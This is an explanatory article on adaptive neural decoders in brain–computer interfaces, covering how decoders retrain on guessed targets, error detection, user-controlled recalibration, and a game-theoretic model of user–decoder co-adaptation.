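# Whose intentions an adaptive neural decoder serves: cases from closed-loop neuroprosthetics

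## What a neural decoder does, and what it can mean to serve an intention

A neural decoder is an algorithm that maps recorded brain or muscle activity to an output, such as the movement of a cursor, a sentence on a screen or a change in electrical stimulation. It is the central part of a brain–computer interface (BCI), a system that lets a person act on a device without the usual route through nerves and muscles. Most work on implanted BCIs aims to help people with paralysis. In November 2025, Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reported that over two decades roughly 90 people had received an implant to control assistive technology.

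Many decoders now retrain themselves during use, draw on information from outside the brain (a camera image, a language model), or respond to an estimated state of the user instead of a command. These additions usually make the device work better. They also mean that part of the output comes from a source other than the user, which raises the question of whose intentions the decoder serves.

### From electrode to cursor and back

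*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), known in the trial as T15, who is paralysed and can barely speak intelligibly. He has used a BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours, for speech and for moving the pointer on his own computer. Four arrays of 64 electrodes sit in his motor cortex. Hardware samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Every 10 to 20 milliseconds, software reduces these samples to two numbers per electrode: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which indicates that nearby neurons fired, and how much power the signal carried.

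When T15 tries to move his right hand, or imagines moving it, the pattern of neural activity across the electrodes changes. One decoder converts that pattern into a velocity for the pointer, and another detects clicks. T15 watches the screen, and if the pointer is heading too low he pushes upward, which changes his neural activity and so changes the next output. Engineers call this a closed loop. It lets users correct for many decoder errors because they can see them, but it also makes decoders hard to judge from recordings alone. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, point out that accuracy on data collected without feedback does not necessarily predict how well a decoder works once the user can react to it.

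Each day begins with calibration. T15 steers toward targets the software displays, and a training procedure fits the decoder to the signals he produces. With the current decoder, a recurrent neural network, he gains control after about 0.8 minutes and spends about 9 minutes a day on calibration in total. With an earlier linear decoder, he gained control after 2 minutes and spent 17 minutes a day on calibration.

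### Why the decoder has to change, and what it never sees

The daily routine is necessary because the signals change over time. Electrodes shift slightly, tissue reacts to them, materials degrade, and the person's strategy changes with practice. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, use the term model drift for a change in the relationship between the recorded signals and what the person is trying to do. They left one participant's cursor decoder unchanged for 142 days. It worked well for about three months, when the cursor's median direction error per trial averaged about 27°. In the later sessions the average was 88°, close to the 90° expected from a cursor moving in random directions.

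Some of this is easy to repair. If a channel's average firing rate rises, software can subtract the new average. It is harder to correct for a change of tuning, where a channel that used to respond most strongly to rightward movement starts responding most strongly to another direction. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, compared 73 sessions from one participant over five years. Even within a session, the weightings that best translated his signals into movement differed by a median of about 41°, and between sessions one to two weeks apart the difference was 71°. Electrodes on the surface of the brain, which record coarser signals, seem to be less affected. In the trial described in *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*, a participant controlled six joints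 with the same decoder in two sessions two months apart.

Users also learn to work with a BCI, somewhat as people learn to ride a bicycle. Madduri and colleagues report from earlier experiments that when the decoder is fixed, users' neural activity reorganises to suit it. If the decoder updates too quickly, users struggle because what they are learning keeps changing. Simultaneous learning by the user and the decoder is called co-adaptation.

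Each decoder update relies on an assumption about what the participant intended, because nobody records the intention itself. During calibration, when the software displays a target on the right, the training procedure assumes that T15 is trying to go right. If his attention wanders for a second, the label is wrong, and the decoder learns from it anyway. In ordinary use the software displays no target, so a system that keeps learning must infer one. Even the 88° above is an angle between the cursor's path and the direction in which the participant was presumably trying to go.

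Pun and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a score that compares current neural activity with activity from a time when the decoder worked. The score's correlation with cursor error was 0.93 in one participant and 0.72 in another. Researchers can use such a score to detect that something has drifted, but not to learn what the person wanted. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) conclude that training labels are design choices and should not be treated as ground truth, which seems right for cursors too.

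### Three levels of intention

"What the person wanted" is ambiguous. In *The phenomenology of action*, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) distinguishes three kinds of intention that operate together. A distal intention is a plan, such as to turn down an invitation this week, that can exist long before the person acts and leaves most details open. A proximal intention applies the plan to the present situation, such as to click "Reply" now. A motor intention sets the movement's direction, force and timing, mostly outside awareness. The higher levels stay active after the lower ones start. The person continues to check whether the action still makes sense given the plan, while the motor system makes corrections too fast for conscious thought.

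Suppose a man with a cursor BCI has all three: the plan to decline, the decision to click "Reply", and an attempted hand movement up and to the right. His decoder has drifted and sends the cursor straight up, but software that pulls the cursor toward nearby buttons brings it to "Reply". The device has not followed his motor command, but it has carried out his present decision. If the nearest button had been "Accept", the same pull would have defeated both the decision and the plan. T15's system applies such a pull to the pointer he moves with his eyes, to make buttons easier to select.

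A decoder that reads motor cortex may not serve its user's intention best by being as faithful as possible to the motor level. In an experiment that Pacherie discusses, participants pointed at a target and were told to stop if it changed colour. When it changed colour and jumped at the same time, their hands often swerved toward the new position within about 200 to 290 milliseconds instead of stopping. A perfectly faithful motor decoder would presumably have reproduced the swerve, which the participants had resolved not to make.

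Some philosophers deny that motor intentions are really intentions, since people have little conscious access to them and cannot weigh them against their beliefs. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, reply that the higher levels of intention constrain the motor level, and that monitoring at all three levels normally catches discrepancies. This is plausible for an intact body, but a BCI puts a decoder between the motor command and its effect, so for its user the agreement between levels depends partly on how the system is engineered.

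### Following and predicting

A decoder follows an intention to the extent that its output depends on the user's present signal, and predicts one to the extent that its output depends on what is usual or likely in the context. To tell the two apart, one can imagine changing the signal while the context stays fixed, then changing the context while the signal stays fixed, and seeing which change alters the output.

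Bayes' rule shows how the two combine. For a signal *s* and two candidate intentions, A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the signal. The second is the prior, the probability the decoder assigns to each option before any signal arrives. Suppose the signal is three times as probable under "Cancel" as under "Send", but the user has chosen "Send" nine times as often in the past. The product favours "Send" by three to one, so the device sends. To cancel, the user must produce a signal more than nine times as probable under "Cancel" as under "Send", and if the prior is strong enough, the user may be unable to cancel at all.

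Few decoders only follow the user's commands. A cursor decoder mostly does, but it has also learned regularities from its calibration task, and one that retrains on guessed targets relies on assumptions about how people move toward targets. A speech decoder passes its estimates of sounds through a language model, which favours common word sequences. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which decoders aimed at low-level features such as articulation are vulnerable to noise and drift, while those aimed at words and meanings may let prior expectations outweigh the neural evidence. Stimulators that respond to a biomarker, a measured brain signal used as a proxy for a symptom, receive no command to follow.

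The boundary is less clear when a signal precedes awareness. According to the same Scientific American article, researchers at the BCI company Synchron can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong on-screen option. A device that acted on this signal would be responding to the user's own brain activity, but it would also be predicting what the user will want a moment later. Matt Angle, head of the BCI company Paradromics, describes a "dial" between agency and speed.

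### Feeling in control and being in control

A user's feeling that the cursor's movements are his own may not settle whether the decoder is serving him. That feeling is the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. Its best-known explanation, the comparator account, comes from research on motor control. On this account, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting sensory feedback. An event feels self-caused when the feedback matches the prediction, and the feeling weakens when it doesn't. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* notes that delays and distortions in feedback do reduce the sense of agency. Rival accounts give more weight to how people interpret events afterwards, or to a blend of internal and external cues.

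BCIs make a good test of the comparator account, because the user's body need not move and vision may supply all the feedback. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) had healthy volunteers steer a cursor by imagining that they clasped the left or right hand, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When the cursor moved as decoded, without added delay, participants said they felt in control on 84% of trials. When the experimenters reversed the cursor's movement, the figure was 20–34%. These results fit the comparator account. But when the cursor moved at random, regardless of brain activity, participants still felt in control on about 39% of trials, with large differences between people. Their sense of control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved toward the side they were supposed to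 aim for, and how well the decoder had read their imagery explained almost nothing beyond that.

These users were new to a slow, noisy interface, so their predictions may have been weak, and someone with T15's experience might be harder to fool. But the same pattern appears with ordinary hand movements. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had a computer secretly discard key presses that would have steered a dot away from its goal. When the dot responded with a noticeable lag, participants felt more in control with this help than without it, although the computer executed fewer of their commands. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, go further and argue that prediction may be unnecessary. Their participants aimed at a target with the arm and cursor hidden, and sometimes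 received false reports of a hit or miss. Ratings of control depended on whether the reported result matched the goal, not on whether the movement had been right. The false reports covered only hits and fairly near misses, which the brain may not distinguish well, so this is stronger evidence about small corrections than about large ones.

An assistive decoder makes small corrections. A user has causal control over the output if a different signal from them would have produced a different output. A decoder that guesses the user's goals correctly can reduce causal control even as the user feels more in control, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the decoder is following their signal.

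A person's brain activity can also drive a device without the person feeling that they are driving it. Nancy Smith, paralysed after a car crash, played simple tunes on an on-screen piano through her implant and said that the keys "just automatically hit themselves". Richard Andersen, who led her trial, says the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to play.

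Responsibility for a device's output is a further question. In *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, the philosopher Dvija Mehta (2025) argues that some BCI outputs are voluntary yet unintentional. A user forms an intention and imagines a movement, and the device acts on what he imagines. If he pictures several chess moves while deciding on one, the device may carry out the wrong one. He imagined that move willingly but did not intend to play it. The argument depends on imagination being the control signal. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient of Neuralink's implant and Mehta's main example, also controls his cursor by attempting to move a paralysed limb, according to Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*. An attempt is probably harder to make by accident than a mental picture.

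The public holds users responsible more readily than Mehta does. In a German survey by Jennifer Schmid and colleagues, summarised in the journal editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, respondents strongly supported holding users responsible for what they do through a BCI. Users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least when the action fails or does harm. But Schreiner and colleagues cite a finding that people also accept responsibility for typing errors that someone else secretly inserted, so a person's own judgement does not settle who is responsible either.

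### Four questions to ask of a decoder

The user's feeling and the decoder's accuracy score are not enough to judge whether a decoder serves the user's intention. It also helps to ask what objective the decoder is optimized for, who set that objective, how a mismatch with the user's intention would show, and who can correct it.

An objective, or cost function, is the quantity that a decoder is built to minimise or maximise. For a cursor, it is typically the gap between the decoded movement and the direction of an assumed target. The user may also care about other things, such as effort or avoiding unwanted clicks. Madduri and colleagues note that designers who do not know what a user cares about, or how much, may be unable to align the machine's objective perfectly with the user's. In practice, engineers choose the objective, and it is already set when the user starts using the decoder.

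Some mismatches are much easier to notice than others. T15 sees at once when the cursor moves in a way he didn't intend. A wrong but fluent sentence is easier to miss, and a stimulator that responds to the wrong brain signal may give its user no visible sign of the error. The ways of correcting a decoder also vary. T15 can switch cursor control off with his eyes, recalibrate it, and edit or rate the sentences his speech decoder produces. When the researchers retrain that decoder on his everyday speech, they use only sentences he has confirmed as correct. In the brain–spine trial, recalibration took place only when the participant or the physiotherapists thought it necessary.

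## Cursor decoders that retrain on a guessed target

Many cursor decoders are Kalman filters. A Kalman filter is a method for tracking something that moves, such as an aircraft on radar, from noisy measurements. In a BCI the filter tracks the movement the user intends, and the measurements are the firing rates at the electrodes. At each time step the filter predicts the cursor's next state from its last one, then corrects the prediction with the new neural data:

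$$\hat{x}_t^{-} = A\,\hat{x}_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_t^{-} + K\,(y_t - C\,\hat{x}_t^{-})$$

The state *x̂* holds the cursor's position and velocity, and *y* holds the firing rates. The matrix *A* describes how a movement usually continues, and *C* describes which firing rates go with which movement. The term in brackets is the difference between the recorded firing rates and those the prediction implied. The Kalman gain, *K*, determines how far this difference shifts the estimate, and it is larger when the neural signals are less noisy. In Bayesian terms, *A* supplies the prior and *y* the evidence, so when the signal is poor, the cursor tends to continue its current movement. The monkey experiment in *Adaptation and learning as strategies to maximize reward in neurofeedback tasks* uses time steps of 100 milliseconds, and many systems use shorter ones.

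Before the filter can run, engineers have to estimate *A* and *C* from examples of neural activity paired with movement. *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* points out that with a healthy monkey, researchers can record the arm together with the brain and take the arm's movement to be what the animal intended. A paralysed person supplies only the neural activity, so Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, train the decoder in two stages. First, the cursor travels to each target by itself while the participant imagines making the movement, which gives the researchers a rough decoder. The participant then steers with that decoder while the software weakens any command at right angles to the ideal direction.

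### ReFIT: pointing every velocity at the target

In 2012 Gilja and colleagues introduced a retraining procedure called ReFIT, for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained", in experiments with monkeys. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* applies it to virtual fingers and describes the steps. The animal first performs about 200 trials with an initial Kalman filter. Software then rotates each decoded velocity in the recording to point at that trial's target, or sets it to zero if the cursor was already on the target. It then refits the decoder, treating the altered velocities as what the animal intended.

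If *v* is the decoded velocity, *p* the cursor's position and *g* the target's position, the label is the decoded speed times the unit vector from cursor to target:

$$\tilde{v}_t = \begin{cases} \lVert v_t \rVert \, \dfrac{g - p_t}{\lVert g - p_t \rVert} & \text{if the cursor is off the target} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{if the cursor is on the target} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the cursor is at (2, 1), the target is at (5, 5), and the decoder outputs a velocity of (5, 0), straight to the right. The unit vector to the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the speed is 5, so the label is (3, 4).

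This assumes that the user always wants to move straight to the displayed target and stop as soon as he arrives. The label also keeps the decoded speed, so if the old decoder was too fast, the rotation doesn't correct that. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces*, which trains a variant of the filter on real arm movements, explicitly treats the monkey's intention as a straight reach even when its own arm follows a curve.

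ReFIT uses the target's position only during retraining. Once the decoder is running, the neural signals alone correct its predictions. In one further change described in *Less is more*, ReFIT treats the cursor's position as known with certainty when computing *K*, because the user can see the cursor on the screen.

The assumption works well in practice. *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* calls intention-based retraining ReFIT's fundamental innovation and reports that the same step improved a neural-network decoder by 35% in two monkeys. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* used designs from this line of work, and its three participants with paralysis typed faster than users of earlier implants. In *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine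 interfaces*, a monkey used a ReFIT filter to control finger and wrist movements together.

T15's decoder learns from nearly the same label, although it is not a Kalman filter. Card and colleagues train it on the vector from the cursor to the target. While the cursor touches the target, they set the label to zero because they assume T15 is trying to hold still. Their cost function penalises the sideways component of the decoded velocity and rewards the component toward the target, up to a limit.

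This is mostly reasonable during calibration, since the participant has agreed to aim for the target on the screen. It would suit ordinary computer use less well, because people rest the cursor beside a button while they decide whether to press it, or steer around a menu that opens when the cursor crosses it.

### Guessing the target at home

Gürel and Mehring (2012) point out in *Unsupervised Adaptation of Brain-Machine Interface Decoders* that calibration interrupts what the user is doing and that performance may decline between calibrations. The alternative is to retrain the decoder on data from ordinary use, which don't specify where the user wants to go.

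In 2015, Jarosiewicz and colleagues retrained decoders on guessed targets for people with tetraplegia who typed on a virtual keyboard. As Wilson and colleagues describe the method, called retrospective target inference, the software labels each time step in a window before a selection with the direction from the cursor to where the click occurred. It leaves out steps very near the click in space or time, and steps in which the cursor was not getting closer. In a later study, one participant kept stable control for 30 days with this method. But the method cannot use data from periods without clicks, such as browsing through a drop-down menu, and it does not estimate how likely each guess is to be right.

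Wilson and colleagues' own method, PRI-T, uses the whole path of the cursor. It is a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which something unobserved (here the target) influences something observed (here the cursor's movement). The model divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each equally likely to be the target at the start. At each 20-millisecond step, the target stays where it is with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to a random cell. In the model, the cursor usually moves toward the target, with some scatter around the exact direction. The scatter is wider near the target, where a small change in position changes the angle more.

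From a recorded stretch of movement, an algorithm works out the most probable sequence of targets, and also how probable the leading candidate was at each step. The new decoder, *D*, is the one that minimises

$$\sum_t w_t \,\lVert d_t - D\,y_t \rVert^2$$

where *d* is the vector from the cursor to the inferred target, *y* is again the firing rates, and the weight *w* is the square of the leading candidate's probability. A step with a 90% favourite gets a weight of 0.81, and a step with a 50% favourite gets 0.25. Wilson and colleagues kept the model general on purpose. For typing, they note, one could add the frequencies of letter pairs, and other systems get a better guess at the goal from a camera.

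The researchers tested PRI-T for 28 days with participant T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. After the first day, all of his decoder's training labels came from inferred targets, though each session also included 30 seconds of instructed rest to reset the cursor's bias. He moved the cursor to randomly placed targets and held it on each for half a second. Within each session, the researchers alternated PRI-T with the first day's decoder, which they adjusted only for shifts in average firing.

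PRI-T was faster throughout, and its lead was largest when T5's neural tuning had moved furthest from the first day's. The fixed decoder averaged 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28, presumably because his neural activity had drifted back toward its earlier pattern.

Longer tests exist only in simulation. With signals that drifted at about the rate of T5's, a fixed decoder took 9.6 seconds per target after 60 days. Decoders retrained every day took 1.5 seconds when retrained on the true targets, 1.5 with PRI-T, and 1.8 when retrained from selections. Both methods of guessing needed the daily updates, and took about 8 seconds when the researchers used a single update to cover the 60 days.

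The numbers are impressive, but the simulated user is a formula that always pushes the cursor toward the current target, so it satisfies the assumption perfectly. T5 nearly satisfied it too. The algorithm was not given the target locations, but he knew them and had no reason to want anything else.

### A change of mind, with coordinates

Suppose a user has written an email. The cursor is at (0, 0), "Send" is at (8, 0) and "Cancel" is at (4, 3). He heads for "Send". At (4, 0) he thinks better of it, turns straight up and clicks "Cancel". Retrospective target inference takes "Cancel" as the target for the whole movement, with these results:

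| Cursor position | Direction he intended | Label from the click | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.80, 0.60) | 37° |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.83) | 56° |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.32, 0.95) | 72° |
| (4, 0), after turning | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0° |

The rule about getting closer does not help here, because his distance from "Cancel" falls from 5 to 3 on the way from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The software therefore keeps these steps, unless they come too early to be in the window. The rule would exclude steps in a full reversal, in which he moved away from the place he later clicked.

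PRI-T can do better because it allows the target to change partway, but it is slow to infer a change. The probability of a jump to one particular cell is 0.001 divided by 399, so the true account, "Send" and then "Cancel", starts out about 400,000 times less likely than the false account, "Cancel" all along. If the scatter of directions has a concentration parameter of 1 (a value picked for illustration) and his path is perfectly straight, each step he takes toward "Send" favours the true account by a factor of about 1.65 on average. The two accounts then become equally likely after 26 steps, or roughly half a second. If he turned sooner than that, PRI-T would give the same false labels as the click did.

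How much damage this does depends on whether the errors tilt in the same direction. Suppose one in twenty of his rightward steps carries the 56° error from the table. The average label for "right" is then about (0.98, 0.04), which is 2.4° too high. If he gave up rightward movements for targets below the line as often as for targets above it, the tilts would cancel and the decoder would only be about 2% too slow. But software usually puts buttons in the same places, and if "Cancel" is always above "Send", the errors all tilt the same way.

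Even then, the tilt doesn't have to grow with each retraining. He sees the cursor veer upward, steers down a little, and still clicks where he means to, so the next set of labels is again based on his real targets. Wilson and colleagues showed this kind of recovery in simulation. They let errors build up until the decoder was at least 70° off, then retrained it on inferred targets for five days. Given enough data, both methods of inference brought the error far below its starting point.

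The rival method in the comparison does not guess targets. It transforms each day's neural activity to resemble an earlier day's and leaves the original decoder in place. In the simulation, it performed worse than retraining on guessed targets, even though it requires no assumption about what the user wanted. Each day's alignment added a small error, the method had no way to remove earlier errors, and some simulated sessions became uncontrollable.

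Guessing the target loses this advantage when the user cannot correct the cursor. When Wilson and colleagues analysed earlier recordings, in which T5 could not react to the decoder, PRI-T failed once his tuning had rotated by about 90°. Retrospective target inference also needs the user to make selections regularly. In simulations with very weak signals, the user rarely selected anything, and the method did worse than alignment.

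### Does success prove the guess right?

Engineers can reasonably defend guessed labels because the outcome tests them. If most of the labels were wrong, the retrained decoder would steer the cursor badly and the user would reach fewer targets. T5 reached his targets faster, so most of his labels must have been about right. Decoders that learn on assigned targets also carry over to free use. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, three participants browsed the web, wrote emails and used a piano application on an ordinary tablet.

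The argument is strong when the target is known independently of the decoder. In free use it becomes partly circular, because the click that counts as a success also supplies the label. If the cursor slips and the user clicks "Archive" when he wanted "Reply", retrospective target inference labels "Archive" as the intended target and trains the decoder to move there in response to the same neural signal. Software could discard any selection that the user promptly reverses, which would help with emails and typing errors, but not when he opens a link by mistake and then decides to read it.

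Wilson and colleagues also studied free use, with data from another participant, T11, a 37-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. In three sessions he had used his implant to type emails, make video calls, search the web and read e-books. They trained decoders on targets inferred from this activity, then tested them on recordings from the same days in which T11 pursued assigned targets. With less than about 20 minutes of data, PRI-T generally did better than inferring targets from clicks. The gap between PRI-T and a decoder trained on known targets narrowed with more data but did not close.

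Free use differed enough to change the effect of some settings. Weighting each step by confidence had helped with T5's data but made T11's decoders worse. Scaling the labels by the decoded speed made little difference for T5 but greatly improved T11's results. This scaling reduced the influence of periods when T11 was not steering, such as when he was reading.

So labels guessed from email and web browsing can train a decoder that points well at assigned targets. The test may understate how well, since T11 could not correct the new decoders as he would in live use. No one knows how often the guesses matched what he wanted, because free use leaves no record of his intentions to compare them with. The researchers also picked sessions in which his control was reasonably good, which is when a click is most likely to be in the right place.

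### Recalibration that the user starts

T15's cursor decoder changes only during the calibration task, with no guessing in the background. He can start the task from a menu whenever he likes, and he can recalibrate the interface's other input methods in the same way. During the task, the screen shows the current error in the cursor's direction. When he is satisfied, he leaves by looking at a corner of the screen. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research team designed the interface with him over 22 months.

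T15 can open the menu with his eyes, which helps because someone whose only pointer was a badly drifted cursor might be unable to select the button that would fix it. Peracha and colleagues found that he used gaze for 88.5% of his time in the interface and the neural cursor for the rest. If gaze control also fails, a care partner can take over with an ordinary mouse. The team added this option 563 days after implantation, according to Card and colleagues' published timeline.

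At first he had to recalibrate movement and clicking together, but since day 612 he has been able to recalibrate either one separately. He can also set the cursor's speed and the click's sensitivity himself, so he can directly correct two faults that he might otherwise have to leave to the training procedure.

Recalibration now changes less of the decoder than it used to. With the old linear decoder, the calibration task refitted the decoder's weights. Researchers train the current neural network in advance, on up to 44 earlier sessions, and the daily task does not change its weights. The task only updates the averages used to normalise the signals and retrains the click decoder. T15 decides when to recalibrate and for how long, but the engineers have decided what recalibration can change.

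Updates that run in the background are harder for a user to supervise. T15's speech decoder retrains this way, and on day 412 the team found and fixed a major bug in the retraining code. His accuracy in everyday use rose immediately. He had been rating his sentences long before that, but a rating shows only that a sentence is wrong, not that the retraining is at fault.

*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends that developers limit such adaptation with checks on held-out data, criteria for detecting drift, and explicit confirmation by the user. The speech decoder's software does the first by setting aside about a third of new sentences and accepting an update only if the updated decoder performs better on them. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) adds that confirmation can reduce the need for separate calibration,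 but only with reliable validation. A cursor that someone uses for email has no obvious equivalent of a confirmed sentence, and asking the user to confirm every click would be intolerable.

### Going back to an earlier decoder

If an update makes the decoder worse, the simplest remedy would be to restore the previous one. None of the menu controls that Card and colleagues list for T15 does this. T15 can recalibrate, but that produces a new decoder from that day's data.

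Whether a reset would work depends on how far the signals have shifted since the earlier decoder was trained. For T11, a decoder trained a week earlier still performed well. T5's first-day decoder was poor after two weeks but much better after four, so old versions may be worth keeping even when they seem obsolete. In the 60-day simulation, however, the first day's decoder ended up close to useless. A reset is therefore a good way to undo a bad update made yesterday, but it may not correct a bias that has built up over months. By then the user may also have adjusted to the newer decoder and would have to adjust back.

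### Undoing errors from brain activity

Users notice most cursor errors at once, and the brain's response to an error may be detectable. Researchers using scalp electrodes have long known of such responses. The 2014 review *Errare machinale est* describes how a BCI can use them to stop or reverse the mistaken command, and to recalibrate the decoder so that the mistake becomes less likely.

Even-Chen and colleagues looked for a similar signal in monkeys' motor cortex, where many implants already sit (*Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*, 2017). The monkeys steered a cursor to a specified target on a grid. When their neural activity indicated that they were about to select the wrong target, the system gave them more time to correct the error. If they had already selected it, the system could delete the selection. Stanford's licensing page for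 the method lists an accuracy of 93% for detecting the outcome of a selection, 83% for predicting it, and a 20% gain in typing rate.

A detector with 93% accuracy can still introduce errors by undoing correct selections. If a decoder gets 10 selections in 100 wrong, and the detector is right 93% of the time about good and bad selections alike, the detector would undo about 9 of the 10 mistakes and about 6 of the 90 correct choices. About two in five deletions would remove something the user wanted. That may be acceptable for letters, which are quick to retype, but much less so for a button that sends a message or moves a wheelchair.

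The signal exists in people too. *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues, 2018) investigated it in two participants. Errors altered activity in the participants' motor cortex, according to a summary from the engineering society EMBS.

Later work corrected movements as they happened, rather than deleting selections. Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023), in *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, stopped a monkey's virtual fingers whenever a classifier detected an error. In one animal, this improved stopping on the target but did not significantly reduce the total time to reach it.

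Gontier and colleagues used a milder intervention for people. When their classifier detects an error, the software cuts the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value without changing its direction. The participant still sees the effect of his command and can change it. They tested this in real time with three men with spinal cord injuries. One improved on every measure. Another, who had poor signals, hit more targets, but his cursor paths were no straighter. The third had rarely missed a target to begin with and did not improve significantly on several measures. All three found the task easier. For one of them, a classifier trained on simple pointing also helped in a click-and-drag task. Like the decoder, the classifier needs recalibrating every day.

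An error classifier can run without knowing the target, but it has to be trained with that knowledge, so it is not a fully independent check on guessed targets. Gontier and colleagues labelled as an error any period in which the cursor moved away from the assigned target, so a participant who deliberately took an indirect path would have produced false examples here as well.

It is also unclear how far the signal reflects the user's judgement. The neural activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away. Gontier and colleagues think that participants saw the error coming, and in three of the four people whose recordings they analysed, activity just before an error resembled activity during one. But the activity just before an error also carried less information about the direction of the target, so the classifier may be detecting, at least in part, a lapse in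 the user's command. Slowing the cursor makes sense in either case, but a lapse in the command would not show that the user thought the cursor was going the wrong way.

If the signal does reflect a judgement, it could improve retraining as well as control. Software could retrain only on clicks that no error response follows, which would exclude the slip that opened "Archive". This would not help the man who turned from "Send" to "Cancel". He clicked the button he wanted, so there would be no error to detect, but the software would still mislabel the part of the movement before he changed his mind.

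## An experiment with two learners: the user and the decoder

Methods that retrain on guessed targets treat changes in the user's signals as drift, but some of those changes come from the user's learning. In a 2026 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a University of Washington group presented a mathematical model of how the user and decoder adapt to each other, and tested it on people. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), gives the equations and results in more detail.

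Fourteen volunteers with no known motor disorders steered a cursor with muscle signals, recorded by electrodes on the skin of the forearm. Using muscle signals instead of brain signals let the researchers test more people than an implant study could. The task resembles cursor control with an implant, because many noisy channels move a cursor in two dimensions and the user sees the result at once. But these participants had healthy arms that they could feel and had used all their lives, so the results may not apply to people with implants.

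### A decoder that starts at random

Each participant wore a grid of 64 electrodes and tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably around the screen. The decoder multiplied the 64 muscle signals by a table of weights, *D*, to get the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. The weights were random at the start of each trial, so at first the cursor did not move as the participant intended. Participants found their own ways to control it, such as using the wrist like a joystick, opening and closing a fist, or pointing with a finger.

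About every 20 seconds, software computed the weights that would have worked best on the latest stretch of data, according to this cost:

$$c_D = \left\lVert D u - \frac{\tau - y}{\Delta t} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda_D \lVert D \rVert^2$$

Here *u* is the muscle activity, *τ* the target's position, *y* the cursor's position and *Δt* the time between screen updates. The first term compares the decoded velocity with the velocity that would put the cursor on the target by the next screen update. Like the ReFIT labels, it assumes that the user always wants to be on the target. The second term penalises large weights, and *λ* sets how heavily. Madduri calls the size of the weights the decoder's "effort", but "sensitivity" is more accurate, because with smaller weights the same muscle activity moves the cursor more slowly.

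The software did not switch to the best weights, *D\**, all at once. It mixed them with the old ones:

$$D_{\text{new}} = \alpha D_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha) D^{*}$$

At the slow learning rate, *α* was 0.75, so each update kept three quarters of the old decoder. At the fast rate, it was 0.25. The researchers combined the two rates with two penalties (100 and 1,000) and two sets of starting weights, for eight conditions. Each participant completed all eight twice, in random order, in five-minute trials.

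### The game between user and decoder

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To use it here, Madduri has to give the user a cost function as well. In the thesis, Madduri assumes that the user minimises the same tracking error as the decoder, plus a penalty on muscular effort. Research on movement gives this assumption some support, suggesting that people avoid needless exertion, but nobody measured these participants' cost functions.

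In one dimension the model is simple enough to work by hand. Put the target at 1. The user produces muscle activity *E*, the decoder multiplies it by *D*, and the cursor lands at *DE*. The two costs are

$$c_E = (1 - DE)^2 + \lambda_E E^2, \qquad c_D = (1 - DE)^2 + \lambda_D D^2$$

For a given decoder, the user's cost is lowest at *E* = *D* / (*D*² + *λ*<sub>E</sub>), and for a given user, the decoder's cost is lowest at *D* = *E* / (*E*² + *λ*<sub>D</sub>). A pair of values that satisfies both equations is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can lower its cost by changing alone.

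Suppose both penalties are 0.01, and an engineer then raises the decoder's penalty to 0.04. The user's penalty stays the same. At equilibrium:

| | Decoder penalty 0.01 | Decoder penalty 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder weight, *D* | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| User's muscle activity, *E* | 0.995 | 1.40 |
| Cursor position (target at 1) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| User's effort, *E*² | 0.99 | 1.96 |
| User's total cost | 0.010 | 0.020 |

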